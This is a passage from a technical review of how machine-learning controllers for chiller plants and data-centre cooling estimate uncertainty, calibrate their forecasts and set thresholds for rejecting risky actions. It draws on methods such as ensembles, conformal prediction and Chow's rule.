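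The seven days count only data from the target building. Before that, the team had set the kernel's 65 parameters using a full year of records from each of several reference buildings. An owner with several similar, well-instrumented offices could do the same, but the owner of one unusual factory probably couldn't.

The team also ran CLUE without the confidence check, which led to more violations and slightly lower energy use. On one simulated January day, the version without the check turned the heating off too early and left a zone outside the comfort range for 135 minutes. The full version avoided this by using the default controller for two time steps during that part of the day. The paper is inconsistent about how the version without the check compared with the ensemble-based controller. It did worse according to one passage, but better in two of the three cities according to another.

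The default controller ran for 26 of the 85 time steps plotted for that day, or about 30%. Some of CLUE's advantage could therefore come from using a dependable conventional program so often, regardless of what triggered the switch. The paper does not report a comparison with a version that used the default controller for the same number of randomly chosen steps, which would have shown how much the uncertainty estimate itself added.

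Tightening the threshold in Pittsburgh lowered the violation rate from about 0.11% to under 0.095%, while energy use rose by about 1%. If the violation rates are percentages, the improvement is less than one 15-minute step a month, so the paper may have mislabeled fractions as percentages. All the results come from simulation, and the team has not yet connected CLUE to real equipment.

### Monte Carlo dropout

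Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Normally, all the units stay on once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching in operation. The controller runs the same input through the network T times, with a different set of units zₜ switched off each time, and calculates

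σ²(x) = (1/T) Σ f(x; zₜ)² − [(1/T) Σ f(x; zₜ)]².

This resembles an ensemble whose members all come from one set of weights. The plant needs to train and store only one network, but each prediction takes T runs. With 20 runs per prediction and 100,000 candidate actions, a decision would take 2 million runs, twice as many as with BCOOLER's ten networks.

The estimate is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but it also depends on the share of units the designer chose to switch off. Switching off 20% generally gives a wider spread than 5% with the same data, and the spread need not shrink to zero as records accumulate. The controller should also use the same T sets of switched-off units for every candidate action, because otherwise two almost identical actions can swap places in the ranking by chance.

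### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

None of the estimates so far tells the controller how much the plant's behaviour varies at random. To include this, a designer can give a network two outputs for each quantity, a mean μ(x) and a variance s²(x), and train it to minimize

½ log s²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2s²(x),

where y is the measured outcome. A larger variance reduces the cost of an error in the second term but increases the first, so the network can't do well by predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the water peaked at 42°F on half of all similar afternoons and at 46°F on the other half, the best prediction is a mean of 44°F with a standard deviation of 2°F.

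Another option is to predict a quantile, such as the temperature that the water will exceed only 5% of the time. During training, the loss is 0.95 per degree when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.05 per degree when it is below. Minimizing this loss gives a prediction that about one outcome in twenty exceeds. The controller can compare this prediction directly with the limit without assuming a bell curve, which is useful for peak readings.

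Both versions need only one run per candidate. But the variance or quantile is itself a prediction learned from past records, and for an untried action it can be small and wrong. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of such networks and add the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average of sₘ²(x) + variance of μₘ(x).

Suppose the networks predict a random variation of 2°F for one action, and their means have a standard deviation of 0.2°F. For a second action, they predict a random variation of 0.5°F, and their means have a standard deviation of 2°F. The total standard deviation is about 2°F for both, but the controller would learn little from trying the first action and perhaps a lot from trying the second, so it makes sense to store the two terms separately.

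### Novelty scores based on distance or density

A novelty score measures how unusual an input is, without predicting its outcome. One version averages the distance from x to the k most similar records:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖.

The program has to rescale the inputs first, because otherwise a water flow that varies by thousands of gallons per minute would outweigh a temperature that varies by a few degrees. A density score instead places a small bump at each record and adds up the heights of the bumps at x, so a low total means few records are nearby.

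Ding and colleagues plotted such a density for their simulated office and found that most zone temperatures clustered around 17.5°C and 21°C, the usual night and day values. An ensemble's prediction errors averaged 0.29°C overall but exceeded 1°C in zones above 32°C, where records were scarce. Even with nearly four years of records from the same controller, 2.1% of predictions were more than 2°C off. Large errors also tended to occur in consecutive time steps, so a good decision might not soon follow to correct a bad one.

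An action's distance from past records is an imperfect guide to the model's error. An untried valve position may barely affect the water temperature, while a tiny change near the point where a second pump starts may matter a great deal. The distance also isn't measured in degrees or kilowatts, so engineers have to relate it to actual errors before they can set a sensible cut-off. Without a search index, comparing 100,000 candidate actions with 10,000 records takes a billion distance calculations per decision.

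Random network distillation scores a new input without searching the plant's records. It uses two networks, as Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) explain in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*. One, g, has fixed random weights. The other, u, is trained to reproduce g's outputs on the records. The score for a new input x is ½(u(x) − g(x))², which tends to be small near the training data and larger elsewhere. Computing it takes one run of each network.

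This score covers only the immediate step, and a well-tried action can lead to a state in which the controller would next do something untried. The new method of Zanger and colleagues covers the later steps as well. It trains u on an artificial reward,

r = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of the future. The long-term value of this reward is exactly g(s, a), so u can recover g if the records cover everything the controller intends to do. In their example, the records contain only action a, but the controller plans to take action b in the third state. The error is then large in the first and second states too, even though action a is familiar there.

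Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this error equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks. In a grid world where programs had to reject tasks they couldn't perform, the method did about as well as large ensembles with much less computation. A chiller plant is far more complex than a grid world, and its sensors can drift.

### Penalizing unfamiliar actions during training

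A policy network produces no candidate actions to filter, so designers often discourage unfamiliar actions during training instead. This is most needed in offline reinforcement learning, which uses only past records. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the estimated value of an action with few records is often too high. A program that looks for the highest value will tend to choose these overestimated actions.

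The penalty can take several forms. The pessimistic Q-learning described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts an amount for limited data each time it updates an action's estimated value. The right amount is hard to set because, as *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* points out, each new estimate builds on the lower bounds from earlier rounds. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions that the policy prefers and raises those of actions in the records, without explicitly estimating uncertainty. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that even their ensemble could need a term of this kind when the records contained only a narrow range of behaviour. Such records are common in plants, where one rule-based program may have produced the entire history.

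A third form, which keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, has had a substantial field trial. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policy π maximizes

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − ℓ(s, π(s)).

Q is the estimated long-term value and a is the recorded action, so the second term penalizes any departure from past practice. The last term, ℓ, comes from a model that predicts the room's behaviour forwards and backwards in time. It penalizes actions for which the two predictions don't match, including actions outside the records. The weight λ determines how far the policy may depart from past practice to achieve savings.

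The team had 15 to 20 months of records for each room and ran the system for over 2,000 hours in 2024. The operator first let it control only four of the units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Relative to the servers' energy use, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under conventional control, and the team observed no breach of the 25°C limit on the air supplied to the servers. The saving covers only these units, not the chillers that supply their cold water. The comparisons used selected periods with similar server loads, a weaker method than BCOOLER's alternating days.

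Zhan and colleagues describe no confidence check at run time. The software averages the policy's latest action with the previous four and writes the result directly to the units. The trial therefore shows that a plant can operate for months without a run-time filter if training keeps the policy close to past practice. It doesn't show what the policy would do in conditions that the records don't cover, where the network would still output an action but give no warning that the data didn't support it.

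A penalty during training doesn't guarantee safety either. On a small test rig with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning did poorly at keeping the air below a stricter limit of 22°C. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a cooling controller that first imitated past behaviour and later had its actions corrected once the policy had chosen them. It had far fewer temperature violations than a version that relied on penalties in the reward, and it still saved substantial power. Those penalties were for overheating, not unfamiliarity, so the comparison is only indirect evidence for run-time checks.

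Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) adds simulated data for conditions that the plant hasn't yet experienced. This lets the policy learn about those conditions, but it makes any confidence estimate trained on the same data harder to trust, because the simulated conditions will look familiar even if the simulator is wrong about them.

A run-time filter adds time to every decision, but operators can tighten it without retraining and can count how often it rejects an action. A training penalty adds no time to decisions, but changing it means training a new policy. A plant can use both, for example by having a separate ensemble check each action from a penalty-trained policy before the action reaches the equipment.

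### Matching the estimator to the plant

The pairings in this table are judgements based on the costs and results above, because the published tests compare only a few of these methods at a time. The data volumes are rough estimates.

| Estimator | Plant it suits | Data from the plant | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of separate networks | Many settings and many limits, such as a chiller plant | A month or more, about 10,000 records | Up to a minute for a large candidate list; grows with the number of networks |
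| Gaussian process | Few inputs and a slow response, such as office heating | Days to weeks, if similar buildings can supply the kernel | A second or two with several hundred records; rises steeply with more |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One large network that is too costly to train several times | As much as that network needs | Often 20 or more runs per candidate |
| Predicted variance or quantile | Demand that changes at random, such as a shopping centre; best inside an ensemble | Months, with many repeats of similar conditions | One run per candidate |
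| Distance or density | Few settings and a narrow operating range | Any amount, though a short history makes most actions look new | Short for small record sets; needs an index for large ones |
| Random network distillation | Many inputs and a tight deadline | Thousands of records | Two runs per candidate |

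## Calibration and why it breaks when the controller chooses

The estimators described so far produce a number that tends to rise when a prediction is doubtful. An operator usually wants something more specific, such as the chance that the water will go above 45°F in the next 15 minutes. Engineers estimate that chance by comparing past predictions with their outcomes. This works fairly well for ordinary past records but is less reliable for actions the controller picks itself, because a search for the lowest predicted energy use tends to find predictions that are too optimistic.

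### Checking calibration by counting

A model can express its forecast of the peak water temperature as a set of quantiles. The forecasts are calibrated if the peak stays at or below the 95% quantile 95% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

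where Y is the outcome and F⁻¹(p) is the predicted p quantile.

Engineers can check this by counting. They take past predictions for records that played no part in training, and count how many outcomes were at or below each quantile. Suppose 1,000 predictions give these invented results:

| Stated quantile | Outcomes at or below it | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 14% |
| 50% | 510 | 51% |
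| 95% | 850 | 85% |

The interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile should contain about 900 of the outcomes, but contains only 710. The model's median is about right, but its intervals are too narrow. The last row matters most for a filter that enforces an upper limit. The peak exceeded the 95% quantile 15% of the time, three times the expected 5%.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. A model that ignored the proposed action and always predicted the plant's long-run range of temperatures could pass the counting check, but a filter using it would treat all candidates alike. Forecasts also need to be sharp, meaning their ranges are narrow. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters more than sharpness for planning. In a confidence filter, the main drawback of a calibrated but vague model is wasted energy, because the filter rejects many actions that would have been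 fine.

Calibrating each quantity separately also doesn't give the probability that all the bounds hold at once. If each of BCOOLER's 24 constrained quantities had a correct 95% bound and the errors were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one reading exceeded its bound. That reading could still be within the plant's limit, but the operator can't treat 95% as the chance that every reading stays within its bound.

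### Why an ensemble's spread is not a probability

BCOOLER's standard deviation leaves out the plant's random variation, so it can badly understate the chance of breaking a limit. In a hypothetical case, the limit is 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.2°F. Actual peaks in these conditions have a standard deviation of 1.5°F. With α = 1, the safety margin rule compares 44.7°F with the limit and accepts the action.

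If the two kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, the total standard deviation is √(0.2² + 1.5²), or about 1.51°F. The limit is 0.5°F above the prediction, which is a third of a standard deviation, so the chance of a violation is about 37%. Someone who treated 0.2°F as the whole uncertainty would calculate that the limit is 2.5 standard deviations away and expect a violation 0.6% of the time.

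More training data would not fix this, because the chance of a violation would still be about 37% even if the networks agreed perfectly. If the rule used the total standard deviation, the filter would reject the action, since 44.5 + 1.51 is above 45. But an action that only just passed this stricter rule would still have a 16% chance of a violation. Reducing that to 5% would require a prediction of about 42.5°F or lower.

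Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that neither ensembles nor uncertainties that a network learns to predict have formal guarantees.

The scores that a program uses to choose among options can be even further from probabilities of success. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) tested programs that chose among 729 ways of setting up a language model for a task. Confidence was measured as the chosen option's share, with the shares of all the options adding up to 1. It averaged 0.0014, or roughly 1/729, although about 60% of the attempts succeeded. The experiment was small (240 attempts) and didn't involve industrial plants, but the arithmetic applies to any long list. With 100,000 candidates of similar merit, each would get a share of about 0.00001 even if all of them were safe.

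### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration keeps the trained model and corrects its percentages. In the table above, the model's 95% quantile covered 85% of the outcomes. The program can look for a quantile that covered 95% of them, perhaps the one the model labels 99.5%, and use that as its bound.

Malik and colleagues built this correction into controllers that go on learning while they operate. Their procedure repeats the following cycle:

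1. Run the controller and add the new records to the existing data.
2. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. Use the calibration set to fit a function R that converts each stated percentage into the observed one.
5. Plan the next actions with the corrected forecasts.

The calibration records have to be separate from the training data because a model's errors on data it was trained on are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Malik and colleagues recommend checking the result on a third set, which would reveal a correction that fits only the calibration records.

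In one experiment, a program ordered perishable goods for a simulated shop, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It used a neural network with dropout to forecast sales of 100 items over the next five days. Recalibration reduced the number of units that spoiled or were out of stock when customers wanted them from 20,506 to 16,793, or by about 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. The uncalibrated program had ordered too little. Recalibration cut shortages from 5.4% to 2.8% of the goods shipped but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%.

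The team also recalibrated the upper bounds a program used in bandit problems. On a census dataset, this raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. On synthetic data that matched the model's assumptions, recalibration made almost no difference, as expected. In a simulation of a running robot, the recalibrated controller needed half as many samples as the previous leading method.

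In the shop experiment, demand came from historical records, so the orders couldn't affect it, whereas a cooling controller's actions affect the temperatures it predicts.

The function R also applies the same correction to every action. If the stated 95% quantile is right for familiar settings and far too low for unusual ones, R's correction will be a compromise between the two. Malik and colleagues note a related problem, in which forecasts of different kinds lead to calibrated but very wide intervals. They add that an uncalibrated model may still lead to good choices if it ranks the actions correctly. Correct ranking is less help to a confidence filter, which compares each prediction with a fixed limit.

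### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build intervals that contain the outcome with a chosen probability, whatever model made the predictions. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, describe the common split version. With δ for the acceptable miss rate, it has four steps:

1. Train the model on some of the records and set aside n others for calibration.
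2. Calculate the size of the error, |y − μ(x)|, for each calibration record.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new input x, use the interval from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

With 999 calibration records and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 2.1°F, every interval extends 2.1°F on either side of the prediction.

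A new outcome is guaranteed to fall inside its interval with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds for any number of records and even for a bad model, although a bad model's intervals will be wide. It requires the calibration records and the new record to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it is one of the 900 smallest at least 90% of the time.

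Only one direction of error matters for an upper limit, so the filter can sort y − μ(x) instead and accept an action if μ(x) + q is within the limit. It can also divide each error by the ensemble's spread σ before sorting, in which case q replaces α in BCOOLER's margin rule. With the figures from the 37% example, a 5% miss rate would require multiplying σ by about 12 rather than 1.

Dividing by σ works well only if larger spreads go with larger errors. Suppose the networks agree to within 0.05°F about another action, but the plant varies by 1.5°F. A multiple of 12 would give that action a margin of only 0.6°F. The intervals would still be right on average across all actions, because others would get more margin than they needed. A total standard deviation that includes the plant's randomness would be a better divisor.

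Fannjiang and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee holds on average over situations, not for each particular input. Suppose 950 of 1,000 actions are routine and 50 are unusual. If the intervals contain 898 of the routine outcomes and 2 of the unusual ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but coverage for the unusual actions is only 4%.

### Plant readings that depend on one another

Records from a working plant are not exchangeable, because readings taken five minutes apart resemble each other. If the model underestimates the water temperature at 14:00 on a hot afternoon, it will probably do so again at 14:05.

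Barber and Pananjady calculated how much coverage this can cost. They consider a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. For a model that was trained on separate data and uses only current readings, the coverage is at least

1 − δ − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2D(τ)].

D(τ) measures how strongly the readings before a gap of τ time steps are still related to those after it. If the relation almost disappears after a day, or 288 five-minute steps, then with 10,000 calibration records the intervals would lose at most about 3 percentage points of coverage, so a stated 90% would mean at least 87%. But 10,000 records is about a month of BCOOLER's operation, and the networks need most of them for training. With 2,000 calibration records, the possible loss rises to 14 points.

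These are worst cases, and many series lose much less. Barber and Pananjady also prove that the bound can't be improved much. With a 90% target, some series lose nearly a quarter of what the bound allows. A model that takes earlier readings as inputs can lose somewhat more, and so can one whose calibration records directly follow its training records.

Seasonal changes are a bigger problem for a cooling plant than short-term dependence. The formula assumes that the plant behaves the same way throughout, so it gives no guarantee for margins set in July from errors collected in April.

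Persistent errors also make it harder to tell whether a model is miscalibrated. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, consider a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only 85% of the outcomes in the next test period. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage is

√[δ(1 − δ)(1/n + 1/m)],

with n calibration records and m test records. For 2,000 calibration records and one day of 288 test records, this is 1.9 points, so a shortfall of 5 points looks significant. Now suppose each hit or miss persists for an hour, which is twelve time steps. The standard error grows to about 6.6 points, and the same shortfall could easily be chance.

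Zhai and colleagues estimate this larger standard error by cutting the calibration record into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between blocks. The blocks have to be much longer than the time that errors persist. When errors persist for extremely long periods, the observed coverage may not follow a bell curve, so the researchers repeat the calibration and testing on many stretches of past data.

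### The optimizer's curse

Even if the predictions for all candidate actions are accurate on average, the prediction for the chosen action will tend to be too optimistic, because an action is more likely to be chosen if the error in its prediction happens to be favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis.

When three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the bias shrinks more slowly than first reported.

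The effect grows with the number of options. Among 100 equally good candidates, the best prediction is better than the true value by 2.5 standard deviations of the prediction error on average. Among 100,000, about the length of BCOOLER's list, the average gap is about 4.4 standard deviations. If all 100,000 candidates would really use 400 kW and the predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 kW, the program would pick a candidate with a predicted use of about 356 kW, but the plant would use 400 kW.

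BCOOLER's errors are not independent, because the same networks predict the results of many similar actions. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all the candidates, that common error shifts all their predictions equally and doesn't affect which one BCOOLER chooses. The remaining effect is 4.4√(1 − ρ) standard deviations, or 1.4 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.44 when ρ is 0.99. The published trials give no figure for this correlation, so the size of the effect in BCOOLER is unknown.

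#### How one bad action gets through

When all candidates are equally good, an optimistic energy forecast does little harm beyond disappointing the operator. Temperature limits are a more serious problem, because the candidates that use the least power tend to be near or beyond the limit.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidate actions would make the water too warm, and that each of these uses less power than any safe action. The filter rejects 990 of them and no safe actions, so an engineer testing it on randomly chosen candidates would find about one mistake in 10,000. But the program picks the action with the lowest power use among those that passed, which is one of the ten unsafe actions the filter missed, so the plant would carry out an unsafe action at every such decision.

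The example is extreme, since in a real plant some safe actions would use about as little power as the unsafe ones. But a controller that minimizes energy use still tends to choose actions near the temperature limit, where a small error in the predicted temperature is enough to cause a violation.

Retraining on the plant's data corrects some of these errors more readily than others. If a chosen action makes the water too warm, the sensors record it, and BCOOLER's next daily retraining should raise the prediction. If the filter wrongly rejects an action, the sensors can't record its result because the plant doesn't carry it out.

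#### Correcting the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the typical value for such options, and moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose the candidates' true power use has a mean of 400 kW and a standard deviation of 5 kW, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 kW. The lowest prediction among 100,000 candidates would be about 351 kW. A fifth of the variance in the predictions comes from real differences, so the correction keeps a fifth of the gap between that prediction and the mean, which gives 390 kW.

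When all the errors are the same size, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes the forecast better calibrated. When they differ, it changes the forecasts for uncertain candidates the most. For low-power candidates that would otherwise be chosen, this has a similar effect to BCOOLER's energy penalty. The correction depends on knowing what is typical, which is hard to establish for settings the plant has never used.

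Cross-fitting is another option. The program chooses an action with models trained on one part of the data, then estimates its result with models trained on another part. Errors that helped the action win are then less likely to appear in the second estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections in economics and finds that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, while methods that resample the data often do well when the options differ moderately. Closely spaced setpoints resemble the first case. BCOOLER's ten networks all learn from the same records, so splitting them into two groups of five would not give an independent check unless the second group were trained on different data.

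*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictive models for robots and vehicles, describes other ways to stop planners from exploiting a model's errors, such as planning only a short way ahead. It still lists uncertainty calibration among the field's open problems.

### When the controller's choices change the data

Engineers can also calibrate on the actions that the controller carried out, whose errors already include the selection effect. If the stated 95% bounds cover only 80% of these actions, recalibration will widen the bounds. But this changes which candidates pass the filter, so the controller starts to choose different actions, and the errors already collected may not describe them.

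*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift because it comes from a change in the controller rather than from outside. The paper deals with a vehicle or robot moving among others that react to it. A similar circular dependence arises in a cooling plant whenever the operators adjust α or retrain the networks.

#### Reweighting past errors

Fannjiang and colleagues studied a simpler version, in which a model learns from data and then picks the next input to test. They call this feedback covariate shift. In their example, protein design, a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones that should work better. The mix of inputs changes, but any given protein keeps the same properties.

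Under these conditions, conformal prediction can give more weight to the past errors that matter most for the new choices. The weight depends on

w(x) = (probability of x in operation) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

Fannjiang and colleagues extend this method to new probabilities that depend on the training data, and prove that the intervals keep their stated coverage. The basic method assumes that w is known (*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, 2022).

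Weighting can greatly reduce the effective number of calibration records. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are close to the temperature limit, and that the new controller will spend half its time there. Each of the 20 records gets a weight of 25, and the others get about 0.5. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted records are equivalent to only about 78 equally weighted ones. If the plant has never operated near the limit, the ratio is infinite, and reweighting can't help.

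The second assumption, that the same action in the same conditions leads to the same distribution of outcomes, is also a problem for BCOOLER. Each of its 15-minute forecasts spans three decisions, so the outcome depends on the next two as well as the current one. If the controller changes how it makes the later decisions, the same action in the same conditions can lead to a different peak. The weights correct only for a change in how often each action occurs.

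#### Carrying a margin from one controller to the next

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow the surroundings to react. In their main example, a car plans a route past a pedestrian, whose behaviour depends on how the car drives. The method starts with a margin that is wide enough to be safe, then repeats these steps:

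1. Run the current plan many times and record the prediction errors.
2. Calculate a new margin from the errors, as in conformal prediction.
3. Add an allowance for how much the next plan could change the pedestrian's behaviour.
4. Make the next plan with the enlarged margin.

The allowance comes from a bound on how strongly the surroundings can respond. If a one-degree change in a cooling plan could shift the water temperature by at most two degrees, a plan that changed by half a degree would need one extra degree of margin. The bound may have to be very loose for a plant where starting a chiller changes the flow abruptly.

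The guarantee covers every round, not just the average over many rounds. With a chosen level of confidence in the calibration data, each new plan stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 5% risk and 99% confidence, the formula requires at least 922 independent runs of each plan. If one run were a day of cooling, that would take two and a half years. Shorter runs would be quicker, but consecutive hours in a plant are not independent. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on the car and pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

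*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar allowance because a threshold calibrated under one controller is valid only for that controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* instead looks for a margin at which the data stop shifting and aims to guarantee safety there.

Other methods keep adjusting the interval during operation, and some of these guarantee only the average miss rate over a long period. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts AdaptNC, which adjusts both its error measure and its threshold, in this group. A long-run average of 5% doesn't rule out a cluster of misses in the hottest week of the year, when violations may do the most damage.

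#### Limiting how far a new controller can depart from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calibrate the controller's freedom to act instead of the width of an interval. They assume the operator has a safe policy, meaning a way of choosing actions that keeps average risk acceptable, and a new policy that performs better but might not be safe. They point out that estimating the risk of several versions of the new policy and picking the boldest one that looks safe runs into the selection effect again, because it favours versions whose risk was underestimated.

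Their method puts a cap c on how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one:

π_c(a | x) ∝ min[π_new(a | x), c · π_safe(a | x)].

π(a | x) is the probability of choosing action a in situation x. With c = 3, an action that the safe policy takes 2% of the time gets a probability of at most 6%, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The program starts with a low cap and gradually raises it. At each step, it estimates the risk from reweighted past data, adding an allowance for the unknown next outcome. It stops at the last cap before the estimate exceeds the permitted risk.

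If a limit violation counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the theorem says that the average violation rate is at most

δ + max(δ, 1 − δ) · s,

where s measures how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration record were replaced. With δ at 5% and s at 0.02, the rate is at most 6.9%. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute in practice, so the program uses an approximation. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, which the weather doesn't.

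Prinster and colleagues tested the policy method in computer experiments on selecting training data and designing sequences. In the design task, eventually more than 80% of the uncontrolled program's proposals broke the constraint. Moderate control improved the final results because the program wasted fewer trials, but those runs permitted violation rates above 60%. The data-selection experiments kept violations to a target of 20%. Either rate would be too high for most limits in a plant.

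The next table compares what these methods promise.

| Method | Guarantee | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fannjiang and colleagues | Each new outcome falls in its interval with probability at least 1 − δ, on average over data and actions | Known action probabilities and an unchanged response to each action |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, at a chosen confidence in the calibration data | A safe starting margin, a bound on how the surroundings react, and many independent runs |
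| *Who Moved My Distribution?* | Safety at the margin where the data stop shifting | The process has to settle |
| AdaptNC | Long-run average miss rate | Continuous updating during operation |
| Prinster and colleagues | Average loss of at most δ plus a term for instability | A safe policy, known action probabilities and a stable mix of situations |

The safe policy of Prinster and colleagues has to include some randomness before the method can allow anything new. A conventional rule-based program might seem a natural choice for this policy, but it is usually deterministic, so any action it would not take has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any cap still gives zero.

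BCOOLER's exploratory steps provide data closer to what these methods need, because the program draws each action with a known probability from the candidates that passed the filter. At about 14 such steps a day, a month would supply around 430 records, all from actions that the existing margin allowed.

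## Setting the rejection threshold

A calibrated filter might estimate that an action has a 1% chance of making the water too warm. Whether to reject that action depends on how much harm the warm water would do and how much the plant would lose by doing something else.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to weigh errors against rejections comes from research on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine that could reject a smudged character instead of guessing. He assigned costs to errors and rejections and derived the rule that minimizes expected cost, now known as Chow's rule. The machine rejects a character when the expected cost of its best guess is higher than the cost of a rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, it rejects any character whose most likely reading has a probability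 below 1 − c. With c at 0.2, that threshold is 80%.

In a plant, refusing an action often means running the fallback controller for one step. Let F be the extra cost of that step, V the cost of a violation and p the probability that the proposed action causes one. The plant should refuse the action if

pV > F, or p > F/V.

Suppose each step on the fallback causes a loss of 10 units and each violation causes a loss of 2,000. The threshold is then 10/2,000, or 0.5%. An action with a violation probability of 0.3% has an expected loss of 6 units, so the plant carries it out. At 1%, the expected loss is 20 units, so the plant uses the fallback and loses 10 instead.

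A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. With a rejection threshold of 0.5%, the plant would average 1.44 violations a day if every action had exactly a 0.5% chance of causing one. Operators who find that unacceptable have underestimated the harm of a violation when setting the threshold. If violations were independent, about 76% of days would have at least one. If they clustered, fewer days would have any, but those days would have several. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in programs built on language models, where errors at successive steps are correlated, so well-calibrated confidence at each step gives limited information about the whole run.

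If the fallback controller can also break a limit, with probability p₀, refusing costs F + p₀V and the threshold rises to p₀ + F/V. With p₀ at 0.2%, the example's threshold becomes 0.7%. If both controllers had a 30% chance of a violation on an extremely hot afternoon, switching would cost 10 units without reducing the risk. Lin and colleagues argue similarly that, for language-model programs, the decision to intervene should depend on whether it would change the outcome as well as on how likely failure is.

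Rejecting an action often has a lower cost when the controller has a list of candidates. If the next-best candidate adds only 2 units of cost and carries almost no risk, the plant should reject the first one at any violation probability above 0.1%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the rejection cost varies from case to case. A fixed threshold of 0.5% is therefore right only if the cost of the alternative is always the same.

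#### What the rule needs to know

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a probability is on. In the example, actions with a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of a violation both pass, so the filter doesn't have to distinguish them. But it does have to distinguish 0.3% from 0.7%, which is hard because at the 0.5% threshold a violation occurs only once in 200 similar actions.

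Errors in the probabilities can also make a single threshold a poor choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A plant could similarly use different thresholds for different limits if its model overestimates some risks and underestimates others.

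The estimated probability may be badly wrong for an action unlike anything in the records. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases in which the model can't determine the right answer even with plenty of data, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs well, such as a smudged letter that could be an O or a Q. But if a letter comes from an unfamiliar alphabet, the model may assign 99% probability to a wrong reading. A plant that relies on estimated violation probabilities therefore also needs some check on epistemic uncertainty.

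The costs are often as uncertain as the probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that cost information is usually unavailable in practice, and BCOOLER's developers had the same difficulty putting a price on a degree of excess water temperature. Chow also considered a version without costs, in which the designer fixes the share of decisions to reject and minimizes errors among the rest. For example, a plant manager willing to run the fallback on 5% of steps might reject the riskiest 5% of the controller's choices.

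### From a probability to a safety margin

A safety margin rule accepts an action if μ + ασ is within the limit. If the forecast is a calibrated bell curve and σ includes the plant's random variation, an action that only just passes has a violation probability of

p = 1 − Φ(α),

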